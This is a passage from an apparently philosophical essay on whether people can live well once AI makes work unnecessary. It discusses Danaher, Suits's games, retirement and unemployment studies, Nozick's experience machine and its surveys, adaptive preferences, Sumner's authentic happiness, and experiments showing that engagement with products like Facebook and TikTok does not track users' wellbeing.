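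Severance and lost agency together come close to the purpose problem, but a person can suffer one without the other. A man who grows vegetables only for himself contributes nothing to anybody else, but he has escaped severance because he can see the results of his effort every day. The remaining threats do not require machines to be better at everything. The bookkeeper's assistant already selects which options to show her, and it could do the same if she still had a job.

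Danaher considers two ways out. One is the cyborg utopia, in which people merge with machines to remain useful. This challenges the second premise, since humans would no longer be worse at everything. According to You On AI Field Guide's *The Virtual Utopia*, Danaher rejects it because it would preserve and intensify the compulsion to produce. The human half of a cyborg would also still be redundant if the machine half could do the job just as well alone.

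In the virtual utopia, which Danaher prefers, people accept that machines are better at producing things and spend their lives on challenges they have freely chosen, which are games in an unusually broad sense of the word. Some of these games might take place in computer simulations, which would raise the question of experience machines, but a village football league would also count.

### Suits and a life of games

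This sense comes from *The Grasshopper* (1978), a dialogue by the philosopher Bernard Suits. Its hero is the grasshopper of Aesop's fable, who plays all summer and starves in winter. In Suits's version, he would rather die than work. Suits defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

The fuller definition has four parts, which a running race illustrates. The runners have a goal, crossing a line before the others do, that can be described without mentioning the race. Rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching it, such as cutting across the infield. The runners use the means that the rules still allow. Finally, they accept the rules because the rules make the race possible. This last part distinguishes a runner, who chooses the inefficient route for the sake of the activity, from someone who goes the long way round because a fence is blocking the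 infield.

Suits then imagines a utopia in which people can have whatever they want by wishing for it. There is no work, and no moral action because there are no wrongs to put right. One resident, John Striver, grows bored and decides to build a house, though he could have one instantly. Another, William Seeker, wants to work out scientific truths for himself, though computers already hold the answers, just as someone doing a crossword chooses not to look at the solution. Both are playing games by Suits's definition. A life of games could therefore include carpentry and physics as well as golf, which makes it much more attractive than it first sounds.

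Games could take the place of work, but they could hardly fill a whole life. Talking to an old friend and lying in the sun also matter, and neither is an attempt to overcome an unnecessary obstacle.

Whether they could fill even that place depends on the value of achieving something one doesn't need. Tasioulas (2024) describes achievement as the exercise of human powers in meeting difficult challenges "for a worthwhile end", and argues that it is the core intrinsic value of work. A good golfer meets difficult challenges, but getting a ball into a hole is not a worthwhile end. Thomas Hurka, however, argues in *Games and the Good* (2006) that doing something difficult is valuable even if its goal is trivial. This seems right up to a point, but if difficulty were all that mattered, the mathematician in Rawls's example, who counts blades of grass, could improve her life by counting them blindfolded.

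Chess partly supports the defenders of games. A computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and people still play chess and follow human tournaments. A player who wants to beat her sister has lost nothing, because her goal never depended on being better than every machine. But most chess players live among people with jobs and have other things to do that matter, so chess doesn't have to be their only source of purpose.

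*All Play and No Work?* rejects the retreat to a utopia of games. Knell and Rüther (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, superefficiency and the end of work*, also reject it but are more hopeful about life without paid work. They think such a life would lack some specific sources of meaning but could still be meaningful enough. This claim is easier to defend than Danaher's because it requires only that people have enough sources of meaning left, not that hobbies be as good as work.

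Suits had doubts about his own utopia. At the end of the book, the Grasshopper has a vision in which people like Striver and Seeker decide that life is hardly worth living if it is only a game. They persuade themselves that houses built by hand are better and that problems solved long ago still need solving. They call the computers enemies of humanity and pass laws against them. In time, everyone believes that carpentry and science are necessary for survival.

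The philosophers Cordasco and Véliz consider a similar policy, in which a society shuts out AI to protect the self-esteem people get from work. They argue it would fail because workers would know they owed their jobs to the policy. In Suits's story it succeeds only because people forget. Cordasco and Véliz suggest that people could instead get self-esteem from play and from pursuing excellence in work done with machines. The second option fits a world where people can still add something to what the machines do.

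### People who have already lost a role

No one has lived through deep redundancy, but many people have lost a role that gave their days a purpose. Retirement is the closest example of losing work while keeping an income. The Bayesian Investor's *Book Review* mentions Bostrom's point that we don't consider retired people or children failures for not having a job, so the stigma of not working is not inevitable. Stevenson cites a 2021 study by Yemiscigil, Powdthavee and Whillans, in which lower-income workers gained a sense of meaning and purpose when they retired. This supports Danaher's low opinion of many jobs. But retired people have a career behind them and usually knew it would end. They also have grandchildren to look after and committees to sit on, and they live in a society that believes they have earned their rest.

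The mechanisation of housework resembles automation in a different way, because it made a job less necessary without removing the people who did it. Many American housewives in the 1950s lived on their husbands' income and had machines to do the heaviest chores, but they stayed busy because standards rose. In *The Feminine Mystique* (1963), Betty Friedan wrote of "the problem that has no name", which Stevenson explains as a sense that their activity no longer served a compelling purpose. Friedan wanted women to keep the machines and use the time for education, civic life, creative work and, in many cases, a paid job. The share of American women in the labour force rose from under a third to 60 per cent by the end of the century.

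In a world without jobs, people in the same position could not take paid work, but the rest of Friedan's advice would still apply. Germaine Greer had already warned women against making a career the new measure of their worth. She said she hadn't fought to get women "out from behind vacuum cleaners" to put them on the board of Hoover. The case is also less clear as evidence about purpose than it seems, because law and custom kept many of these women dependent on their husbands, so confinement may have made them unhappy. The bookkeeper, by contrast, has her own income and can leave the flat whenever she likes.

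Stevenson's account of men who lost the role of provider is more discouraging. As employers came to want physical strength less and qualifications more, and as more women earned wages, many men lost the role they had built their identity on. Stevenson says that those who lost jobs or stable work too often also withdrew from their roles as partners, parents and volunteers. But these men had lost money and standing while others around them kept both, which would not happen in the same way if everyone stopped working at the same time.

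Unemployment does the most harm. Marinescu cites a 2009 study by Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter, which estimated that losing a long-held job raised death rates among men in Pennsylvania by 50 to 100 per cent in the following year. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only factory had closed. The villagers had far more time to read, but they borrowed about half as many books from the library as before. People in both places had also lost much of their income, so we cannot attribute all the harm to a loss of purpose.

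A German study comes closer to isolating the effect of the role. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) followed long-term unemployed people as they reached retirement. Their life satisfaction rose considerably, even though they had no job before or after. People who retired from a job showed no such rise. Much of the misery of unemployment therefore seems to come from being out of work at an age when society expects people to work, and a society without jobs would presumably drop that expectation.

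| Situation | Income continues | Most other people have a role in work | Useful things left to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Housewives after mechanisation | Yes, through a husband | Yes, men | Yes, including paid work |
| Men who lost the provider role | Often reduced | Yes | Yes |
| Unemployment | Much reduced | Yes | Yes |
| World without jobs | Yes, if governments share the gains | No | Yes |
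| Post-instrumental world | Yes, if governments share the gains | No | Very few |

On the whole, the historical cases suggest that people can live well in a world without jobs if they have money and nobody looks down on them. But people in every case still had something useful to do, so the cases offer almost no evidence about deep redundancy.

They also give reason to worry about the years in between, when AI has taken many jobs but most people still define themselves by having one. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, considers the common reply that people who lose their jobs can find meaning elsewhere, in sport, family, hobbies or civic life. The economist Daniel Susskind, for example, thinks people find meaning in work mainly because they spend so much of their lives there, and could find it in other activities if they spent their time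 on those instead. Scripter grants that the link between work and meaning depends on circumstances, but argues that present circumstances make losing a job especially damaging. He draws on Anne Case and Angus Deaton's research on "deaths of despair" in the United States, which describes how marriage, community and self-respect declined along with working-class jobs.

Scripter adds that people build up much of the meaning in their lives over many years, so a new activity may be just as worthwhile as the old one and still not replace it. The bookkeeper could join a pottery class and enjoy it, but it would not build on her thirty years of learning, as her work did. A child who grows up after office jobs are gone will not have that particular loss.

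## Whether being content and occupied is the same as living well

A child who never expects to have a job may grow up to spend her evenings happily with an AI assistant and never feel that anything is missing. Her life may be perfectly good, or she may only have been placated.

A person is placated when she feels content and keeps returning to the source of her contentment, but that source takes no account of whatever else is good for her. Because the last condition is about the source, two people can have identical evenings even though only one of them is being placated. Suppose the bookkeeper's estranged brother rings while she is deep in conversation with her assistant. An assistant designed to look after her will suggest that she pick up, while one designed only to keep her talking will carry on with its story.

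People can be placated without anyone planning it. Mustapha Mond plans it in *Brave New World*, but The Gradient argues that companies which measure clicks and engagement end up with platforms that are "terrifyingly adept at keeping people hooked". A source of placation that is indifferent to people's welfare can also do them good by accident. A pub landlord who only wants to sell beer may give a lonely man his only friends. Placation therefore doesn't prove that a life is going badly, but it makes contentment and regular use poor evidence that the life is going well, because the source would have aimed at both whether or not it was.

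Rest looks like placation from the outside, since a tired nurse on her sofa is content and doing very little. But she gets up when she has recovered, and the rest helps her with everything else she cares about. Morphine for a broken leg lets a patient sleep and talk again, and a good doctor watches for when to stop it. A clinic that renewed the prescription every month without examining her would be placating her with the same drug. Entertainment is harder to distinguish from placation, because novelists also want their readers to come back. The difference is partly one of degree. A novel ends, and its author can't rewrite the next chapter to keep a particular reader from going to bed.

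Wireheading is the direct stimulation of pleasure in the brain, without any accompanying activity or story. The idea goes back to a 1954 experiment in which James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would press a lever hundreds of times an hour to send a current into certain parts of their brains. A human wirehead would be content without being occupied. Later research, notably by Kent Berridge, suggests that such stimulation can produce craving with little pleasure, so an animal that keeps pressing the lever isn't necessarily content. Similarly, people who keep returning to a product may crave it without getting much pleasure from it.

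A hedonist can also use this definition of placation. For her, the rest of a person's good is the pleasure that person will have or miss later.

### Nozick's experience machine

The Gradient also holds that human benefit "must ground out in the lived experience of humans". If that means only experience counts, then someone who felt content all her life had a good life, whatever kept her content. The best-known argument against this view is Nozick's "The Experience Machine", from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick asks you to imagine floating in a tank while neuropsychologists stimulate your brain through electrodes, so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend.

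Nozick's later version removes several distractions (*The Examined Life*, 1989, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*). He asks whether you would plug in for the rest of your life, forgetting that you had done so. Friendly beings from another galaxy run the machines, and everyone else can use one too, so you needn't stay outside to help them.

Philosophers have built the following argument on this question. Its first three steps are close to those in *Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018).

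1. Life in the machine would feel much better than life in reality.
2. Most reasonable people, told to ignore their duties to others, would still refuse to plug in.
3. The best explanation is that reality matters to them in itself, and not only because of how it makes them feel.
4. The best explanation of why it matters to so many reasonable people is that contact with reality is good for them in itself.
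5. So wellbeing depends on more than experience, and hedonism is false.

The first step is true by stipulation, and the second is a prediction about people. Nozick's reasons for refusing to plug in belong to the third. He thought people want to do certain things, not just experience doing them, and want to be a certain kind of person, which someone floating in a tank is not. He also thought they want contact with something deeper than a human-made world.

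Some writers skip the fourth step and argue that if hedonism were true, nearly everyone would plug in. That doesn't follow, because hedonism is a theory about what is good for people, and people often refuse things that are good for them. The full argument is better but less certain, because someone can always explain the refusals differently.

### What people choose

Nozick did not run a survey, but in 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard put a reversed version of his question to undergraduates. As The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man comes to your door, tells you that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you want to be unplugged. One group heard nothing about their real lives, another heard that they were in a maximum-security prison, and a third heard that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

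Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave students Nozick's original question and several variants. In one variant, the students advised a stranger called Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had enjoyed that half much more. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) compared a short version of the machine question with a pill that gives the same pleasure. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, kept the Boris case but made his two possible lives equally happy. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, a set of workshop slides, asked some American adults about a machine for their own use, and asked others to suppose that all their family and friends were already in machines of their own.

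| Who asked | Situation | Share choosing the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers (2014) | Nozick's original question | 16% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Short version of the machine | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven | A pill instead of a machine | 53% |
| De Brigard | Already in a machine, real life unknown | 46% |
| De Brigard | Already in a machine, real life in prison | 87% |
| De Brigard | Already in a machine, real life rich in Monaco | 50% |
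| Weijers (2014) | Boris, far happier in the machine | 54.5% |
| Rowland | Boris, equally happy in both | 10% |
| Weijers (2018) | A machine for oneself | 42% |
| Weijers (2018) | The same, with family and friends in their own machines | 68% |

De Brigard's explanation was status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. There is good evidence that people have this bias. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) cites studies in which researchers gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, and only about one in ten swapped when offered the other. People who are this reluctant to swap a mug may well be reluctant to swap their whole life. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds risk aversion as another possible influence.

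The bias explains less than it first seems to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the 84 per cent who chose reality in Nozick's version with the 13 per cent who did so in De Brigard's, but those 13 per cent were choosing a reality in which they were prisoners. The fairer comparison is with the students who were told nothing about their real lives. More than half of them would have given up the only life they had known for an unknown one, just because it was real, even though a preference for the status quo should have held them back. De Brigard's groups were also small, with only 24 students in each, and the results for the students who were told nothing and those who were told about Monaco differed by a single student.

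The philosopher Basil Smith objected in 2011 that leaving a machine also means leaving everyone you know. The students who turned down Monaco may have been staying for their friends. Weijers's later survey suggests that this matters a great deal, since many more people accept the machine when their family and friends are already out of reach. He attributes 16 points of the roughly 40-point shift between Nozick's question and the first Boris case to removing distractions from the story, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to Boris's having already spent half his life in a machine. On these figures, the last change, which corrects for the status quo, explains under a third of the shift.

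### How much reality counts

Rowland points out that choosing the machine for Boris doesn't make someone a hedonist. A simple formula shows why. Suppose a person judges the value of a life to the one who lives it as

value = P + k × R

where P is the pleasure in the life, R is 1 if it is lived in reality and 0 if it is lived in the machine, and k is the weight that reality has. For a hedonist, k is zero. Everyone else should choose reality whenever k is greater than the extra pleasure the machine offers. When the machine offers far more pleasure, only people with a large k will choose reality, and about 45 per cent of Weijers's students did. When it offers no extra pleasure, any k above zero is enough, and 73 of Rowland's 81 participants chose reality.

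The people who chose the machine in the first Boris case may therefore be hedonists, or they may think that reality counts but pleasure counts for more. Rowland calls the second view "Pleasure-Weighted Non-Hedonism", which seems sensible. Someone facing a lifetime of pain might well be better off in the machine and still lack something. The students who chose reality for Boris cannot be consistent hedonists if they accepted the story as told.

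Rowland's own result has a weakness, which critics call the freebie problem. If two lives are equally pleasant and only one is real, even someone who is 99 per cent sure that hedonism is true should pick the real one, because they give up no pleasure and the real life might be better. Another criticism, in the encyclopedia, is that Rowland gave people no way to say that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland asked for reasons, and only one of the 73 people said that it made no difference, while most said that reality matters in itself. So the study is good evidence that k is above zero for most people, but hardly any evidence of how large it is.

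People may also fail to imagine the case properly. Weijers found that about a third of those who refused Nozick's machine didn't accept the scenario as described. For instance, some worried that the machine might break down. Training in philosophy doesn't seem to prevent this. Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, found signs of such failures in 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality and 39 per cent of the non-philosophers who did.

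The pill result bears most directly on placation. The encyclopedia's objection is that a pill of this kind changes how someone feels without giving her a false picture of the world, so refusing it would show a preference for feelings that suit one's situation, not for reality. That is a fair objection to using the pill to test Nozick's argument, but the bookkeeper's evenings are more like the pill than the tank, because she knows where she is and what she is talking to. If about half of people would accept pleasure that doesn't deceive them about their situation, people probably don't share a firm intuition that a life like hers is bad.

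### What a hedonist can reply

Hedonists have other explanations for the refusals. One is that people can't put morality aside when told to. Löhr's philosophers gave answers such as "I cannot ignore my husband and son", which is a good reason to stay outside but isn't evidence about whose life would be more pleasant. Another, from *In Defense of Happiness* (Silverstein 2000), is that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire for reality. People who deceive themselves usually suffer for it later, so we learn to dislike self-deception even in the one case where it would do no harm.

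People who refuse the machine are turning down pleasure, so Silverstein has to suppose that they are unconsciously pursuing it anyway, and it is hard to see what evidence could count against that. A weaker version of his reply is more believable. The thought of climbing into a tank is unpleasant now, and people avoid small immediate discomforts even when this means losing larger benefits later, as when they put off going to the dentist.

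A hedonist can also accept that people care about reality but deny the fourth step. Most people also care about their reputation after death, yet it is an open question whether insulting a dead man makes his life go worse. These replies show that the machine alone doesn't refute hedonism. But they give no positive reason to think that only experience matters, and most of Rowland's participants thought other things matter too when the extra pleasure was removed.

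Desire theories have less trouble with the experience machine, because most people want to live in reality and plugging in would frustrate that desire. But some people want to plug in, and a simple desire theory implies that they would be better off inside. Whether that is a problem for the theory depends on where their desires came from.

### Adaptive preferences

In Aesop's fable, a fox fails to reach some grapes and decides that they were sour anyway. The political theorist Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to describe adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting what they want to what they can get. Elster thought that the pain of wanting something out of reach causes this adjustment without the person noticing. He contrasted it with deliberately learning to like one's situation, as someone might after moving to a small town for her husband's job. The fox didn't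 set out to dislike the grapes, and he would probably want them again if he could reach them.

The economist Amartya Sen saw a serious problem with measuring wellbeing by asking people how they are. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he discussed a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In the survey, 48.5 per cent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of widows, who were one of the most deprived groups in India. Sen thought the widows were no healthier, but had learned to expect so little that they didn't regard their condition as something to complain about.

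The philosopher Martha Nussbaum gave similar examples in *Women and Human Development* (2000). A woman called Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for decades. Men doing lighter work earned more and could win promotion, and she accepted this as the way things were. In a dry district of Andhra Pradesh, women without clean water or enough food did not think of their situation as unjust until they began discussing it through a government programme. Nussbaum concluded that a society should judge how people are doing by what they are able to do and be, and she drew up a list of central capabilities, including bodily health, play, and control over one's surroundings.

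These examples don't all show the same thing. Some of the widows may have felt ill and thought it improper to say so, so their answers were wrong but their preferences had not changed. Others may have stopped minding. A survey can't easily tell these two groups apart, for the same reason it can't easily tell adaptation from rescaling.

The bookkeeper also differs from the fox, who couldn't reach the grapes, because she has the money and free time to join the choir down the road. Elster suggested that if a person is free to do something and free not to do it, necessity can't have shaped her wish to do it. By that test her preference for the assistant is her own. But she may have stopped wanting the choir because something easier was always available, and after enough easy evenings, meeting strangers could seem like more effort than it is. Convenience might reduce what she wants, as poverty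 did for the widows, and a test based only on whether she had alternatives wouldn't detect it.

### Whether it is paternalistic to discount contentment

A researcher who hears "I'm satisfied" and writes down "adapted" has replaced the other person's opinion with his own. People whose answers are treated this way have often objected. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes (2009) pointed out that when many disabled people say their lives are good, others dismiss this as adaptation because they are already sure that disability is a misfortune. If high satisfaction among disabled people counts as a symptom, nothing they say can count as evidence that their lives are going well. Uma Narayan (2002) described veiled women of the Pirzada community in Old Delhi who could say precisely what burdens the veil placed on them, and what standing and security they would lose by giving it up. They had made the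 bargain knowingly, and an outsider who pitied them for not seeing its burdens would have misunderstood them.

Adaptation is also often wise. A man of forty who no longer wants to play professional football has adjusted his wants to what he can get, and he is better off for it. So a preference isn't suspect just because circumstances shaped it.

These are strong reasons against dismissing whole groups of people, but they don't show that self-reports are always right. The programme in Andhra Pradesh suggests a more respectful way of checking them. The organisers gave the women information and new options, and the women changed their own minds. The same could work for the bookkeeper. If she spent a month singing with the choir and then went back to the assistant, her preference would deserve more trust. If she stayed with the choir, she would have corrected it herself. But the test takes effort,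 and someone who no longer likes making an effort may decline to take it.

### Sumner's authentic happiness

The philosopher L. W. Sumner tried to respect people's own judgment while allowing for such mistakes. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), he argued that a person's life goes well when she is authentically happy. In his account, she is happy if she feels satisfied with her life and judges that it meets her own standards. Her happiness is authentic if it is informed, meaning it doesn't depend on ignorance of her situation, and autonomous, meaning her standards are her own rather than the product of indoctrination or manipulation. On this view, we should take her word for how she is doing unless we have a particular reason to doubt one of these conditions.

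On Sumner's view, a person doesn't need to know everything about her life for her happiness to count as wellbeing. A fact is relevant only if learning it would change how she feels about her life. Sumner imagined a woman who has been happy for years with a partner who was deceiving her. When she finds out, she may decide that those years were worthless or that they were good anyway. Sumner leaves the decision to her, which makes his view less paternalistic than a list of goods.

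It also creates a difficulty, because whether a fact is relevant depends on how she would react to it, and her reaction can change. Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant gradually persuaded her that it doesn't matter whether anyone real cares about her. She would then pass the information test, since the truth about her evenings would no longer disturb her. Only the autonomy condition could rule this out, so Sumner needs a way to tell manipulation from ordinary influence, such as the way friends change our standards. The best clue may be whether the persuasion would still have worked if the assistant had told her openly what it was doing.

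### Three cases

A widower in his seventies, whose friends have mostly died, talks every evening to an AI companion. In one version of this case he knows that it is a machine, and in another he believes he is writing to a widow in Leeds and feels exactly the same pleasure. In the last case, a whole population spends ten years debating what to do with its abundance. Its members try both demanding and easy lives, and nearly all of them choose comfort, while remaining free to change their minds.

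| | He knows it is a machine | He thinks it is a person | The population that chose comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Good for him, if he is happier than he would otherwise be | Just as good, while the deception lasts | Living well, if the pleasure lasts |
| Desire theory | Depends on whether he wants talk or affection | Worse, if he wants a real person | Living well |
| Objective list theory | Pleasure, but probably no friend | No friend, and a false belief as well | Missing achievement, at least |
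| Sumner | Good for him, if the satisfaction is his own | Depends on how he would take the truth | Living well, for those who chose |

A hedonist and a list theorist might well give the widower who knows the truth the same advice. Both think his pleasure is good for him, and both would want to know what the companion replaces. If he would otherwise sit alone with the television, he gains. If he has stopped going to the bowls club, he may have lost something on either theory. Trials of AI companions can partly settle which of these is happening. The two theorists still disagree about whether friendship requires someone on the other side who cares. In 2016 the philosopher Ben Bramble doubted that a machine could give people even the pleasures of love and friendship, because AI was so primitive in its language and facial expressions. That doubt is out of date for written conversation, but even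 a machine that reproduced the pleasure perfectly would not settle whether friendship requires someone who cares.

Lonely people may also have more reason than others to accept such comfort. In Weijers's 2018 survey, people who had felt depressed during the past week were more willing to enter Nozick's experience machine, though he tested many variables without correcting for multiple comparisons, so this may be chance. Weijers assumes that most people who answer Nozick's question have roughly average lives, and a widower with no friends left may have much less to give up.

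Whether the widower who believes in the woman in Leeds is living well depends on whether a fact he never discovers can make his life worse. Hedonists say it can't, so they can object only to the risk that he will find out. Shelly Kagan raised the same question with the example of a businessman who dies happy, not knowing that his family and colleagues only pretended to love and respect him. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer reply, on behalf of hedonism, that when we compare his life with an undeceived man's, our judgment is partly moral, because the undeceived man does more good in the world. Our disapproval of the liars may also affect that judgment. We can remove that influence by supposing that nobody lied to the widower and he simply misread a notice saying that the service was automated. If he still seems to be missing something, our disapproval of liars can't be the reason.

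On a standard desire theory the widower is worse off, because he wants a real person's affection and doesn't have it. A version that requires only the belief that one's desires are satisfied gives the same answer as hedonism. For Sumner, the answer depends on how the widower would react to the news. His present happiness is authentic if he would laugh and carry on writing, but not if he would be heartbroken. So two men who spend their evenings the same way and hold the same false belief could differ in how well their lives are going.

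The population is the hardest case for anyone who thinks comfort is not enough. Its members are neither deceived nor deprived, and they know what they are giving up. Adaptive preference therefore explains their choice poorly, and outsiders who call it a mistake can be accused of paternalism. Most people today might still call it a mistake. Kelly Inglis (2021) asked participants at a Chinese university about a future in which every sentient being is plugged into a machine that gives pure pleasure, with no simulated world. Only 5.3 per cent thought it a good future to aim for. That scenario differs from this population's life, which still includes conversation, food and gardens, and which its members chose for themselves.

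Only a strict list theorist has to say that these people are living badly in some respect, because only on that view can achievement benefit someone who knows what it is like and doesn't want it. On hybrid theories, a good benefits a person only if she enjoys or wants it. The strict view is not absurd, since parents make children practise the piano on the same assumption. But parents usually expect the child to thank them later, and these people have already told us that they won't.

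Weijers's survey suggests a more likely way for a real society to get there than ten years of debate. People became much more willing to enter the machine when everyone close to them had gone, so each person who chooses comfort could give the others less reason to stay. A town could lose its choir and football league even though each person had made a reasonable choice and most would have preferred to keep both.

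Even if the first generation chose it together, their children would not have. The children would grow up wanting what was around them, like the orphan in the monastery, and their parents' reflection can't replace their own. To give them the same choice, the society would need people who still practised the harder ways of life well enough to teach them, but nearly everyone has decided that those ways aren't worth the trouble.

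## Whether engagement tracks wellbeing: evidence from present products

A society could settle into comfort without debating it if each company kept adjusting its products to whatever people used most. Companies have detailed records of engagement, meaning how much and how often people use a product, but almost none of how their users' lives are going. So a company that wants to know whether a new feature is good for people will often show it to some of them and measure how long they stay.

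Under the assumption economists call revealed preference, the bookkeeper's use of her assistant every morning counts as evidence that it is good for her. This inference is often sound. Someone who walks past two bakeries every morning to reach a third probably likes the bread there. But people also do things in the moment that they would rather not do, and they use some products mainly because everyone around them does. In both cases, use can rise while the benefit falls.

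### Two selves sharing one user

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) mathematically model people who do what they would rather not do. The company in their model wants only to make its users happy, but it goes wrong because it takes use as a sign of happiness. They compare the company to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and kindly refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

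In the model, a reflective self and an impulsive self share one user. The reflective self decides whether to open the app at all. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. If the item appeals to it, the user goes straight on to the next one, whatever the reflective self wants. If not, the reflective self can stop. The outcome depends on four numbers:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while she is still interested.
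- W is the value of whatever else she could be doing in that time.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self wants another.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A session then has two parts. While the reflective self is interested, she gains v − W from each item, and this lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that she has had enough, but she is stuck until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This takes p/(1 − p) further items on average, and each costs her W. Adding the two parts gives:

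session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the value would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app.

Suppose the bookkeeper has a video app with v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, and the company steadily makes its videos harder to stop watching but no better.

| Moreishness (p) | Average number of videos watched | Value to her |
|---|---|---|
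| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, she would watch 29 videos and end up 9 worse off, so she stays away. A company that looks only at session length will see an improvement at every step until she suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only moreishness changes, the setting with the longest sessions leaves the user with no benefit. In this example, that setting is a moreishness of about 0.91, at which she watches 20 videos.

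Better videos could also have produced a session of 20 videos. If moreishness is 0 and q rises to 0.95, she watches 20 because she wants to, and they are worth 20 to her. The company can't tell this session from the worthless one by its length.

Moreish content is often more enjoyable too, so watching more of it isn't always worse. Suppose each video's value rises with its moreishness, so that v = 2 + p. As moreishness increases, the value of a session climbs from 10 to nearly 15, when she watches about 12 videos, and then falls as sessions lengthen to almost 30 videos. Engagement therefore tracks value only until sessions reach about 12 videos. VanderWeele and Teubner expect some AI products to follow this pattern. Practising conversation with a chatbot may help a shy person at first, but later give him a way to avoid talking to other people.

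The model assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the user's real ones. A hedonist might disagree, since an hour of silly videos could be the most pleasant part of a day even if the person later disapproves of it. The model also assumes that the reflective self can predict what a visit will be worth to her. She therefore never opens an app that makes her worse off on average, and everyone who uses a product gains at least a little from having it. If an experiment shows that people feel better without a product they use every day, the model can't be the whole explanation.

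### What happens when people leave social media

Several experiments have tested this by paying people to stop using social media. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues ran the best known of the early ones, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2019), before the 2018 American midterm elections. They randomly assigned 580 people to deactivate their Facebook accounts for four weeks and compared them with 1,081 others, according to the summary in *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020), a study of tools for self-control on Facebook. People who left Facebook spent more time with family and friends and more time watching television. Their subjective wellbeing rose, and they kept using Facebook less after the experiment ended.

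Wellbeing rose by about 0.09 of a standard deviation, the usual unit for comparing effects across questionnaires. An effect of this size would move someone in the middle of the population up three or four percentile points. Those who left also knew less about the news, and anyone who considers knowledge part of a good life would weigh that loss against the gain.

Two of the same economists later worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, on a much larger version. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on that platform. A randomly chosen 27 per cent were offered $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election. The rest received $25 to stay off for only the first week, so everyone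 had some experience of leaving. At the end, participants reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

An index of the three answers improved by 0.060 standard deviations for people who left Facebook and by 0.041 for people who left Instagram. The Instagram result is statistically significant on its own, but not after adjusting for the 61 outcomes the researchers had planned to test. For comparison, they cite an average improvement of 0.27 standard deviations from psychological interventions.

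These effects are small, and they don't support the view that social media explains most of the recent unhappiness among the young. (On a different index, young people's emotional state worsened by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022.) But participants felt slightly better on average after losing something they used every day, whereas revealed preference implies they should have felt worse. The extra $125 may have cheered some of them up, though the study was designed to limit such influences.

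Tracking data showed that people who left Instagram spent all of the time they saved on other smartphone apps, and people who left Facebook spent most of it on them. The improvement therefore mainly reflects a switch from these platforms to other apps. The experiment provides little evidence about how people would feel if they spent the time with friends.

Complete deactivation removes the good parts of a product along with the bad. According to *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'*, many Facebook users who struggle with self-control don't want to leave. They might want to scroll the news feed less but still post in a university group. In the two-selves model, the feed is probably more moreish than the group, and an average over both could hide a large loss from one and a large gain from the other.

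### Products that users would prefer not to exist

People may also use a product because quitting alone is worse than quitting along with other users. To measure this, economists first need honest answers about what the product is worth to people. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025) used a common method, in which respondents marked which cash offers on a list they would accept for leaving Instagram for a month. The researchers then picked 1 respondent in 100, chose one row of the list at random, and carried out that person's choice for that row. Exaggerating couldn't raise the offer, so respondents did best by telling the truth.

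In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and three colleagues asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to leave a platform for four weeks while everyone else stayed. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram, so by the usual reckoning both products were valuable. But when asked about leaving together with other students at their university, users would on average have paid $28 to have everyone, including themselves, off TikTok, and $10 to have everyone off Instagram.

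The two answers are consistent. A student who leaves Instagram alone may miss the invitation to a party. If everybody leaves, the host finds another way to invite people, and nobody misses the invitation. Much of the $47 therefore compensates the student for being left out, a problem the product itself creates. Bursztyn and his colleagues call this a product market trap, because it is reasonable for each person to stay even though many would prefer a world without the product.

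The students had to imagine a campus without TikTok, and may have done so inaccurately. They are also more exposed to what their peers are doing than most adults are. Still, the result shows that people can use a product without benefiting from it, even if they are neither weak-willed nor mistaken. The sums that forecasters expect people to ask for giving up chatbots may partly reflect a similar fear of being left behind. Asking people who use AI at work the second question would show how much.

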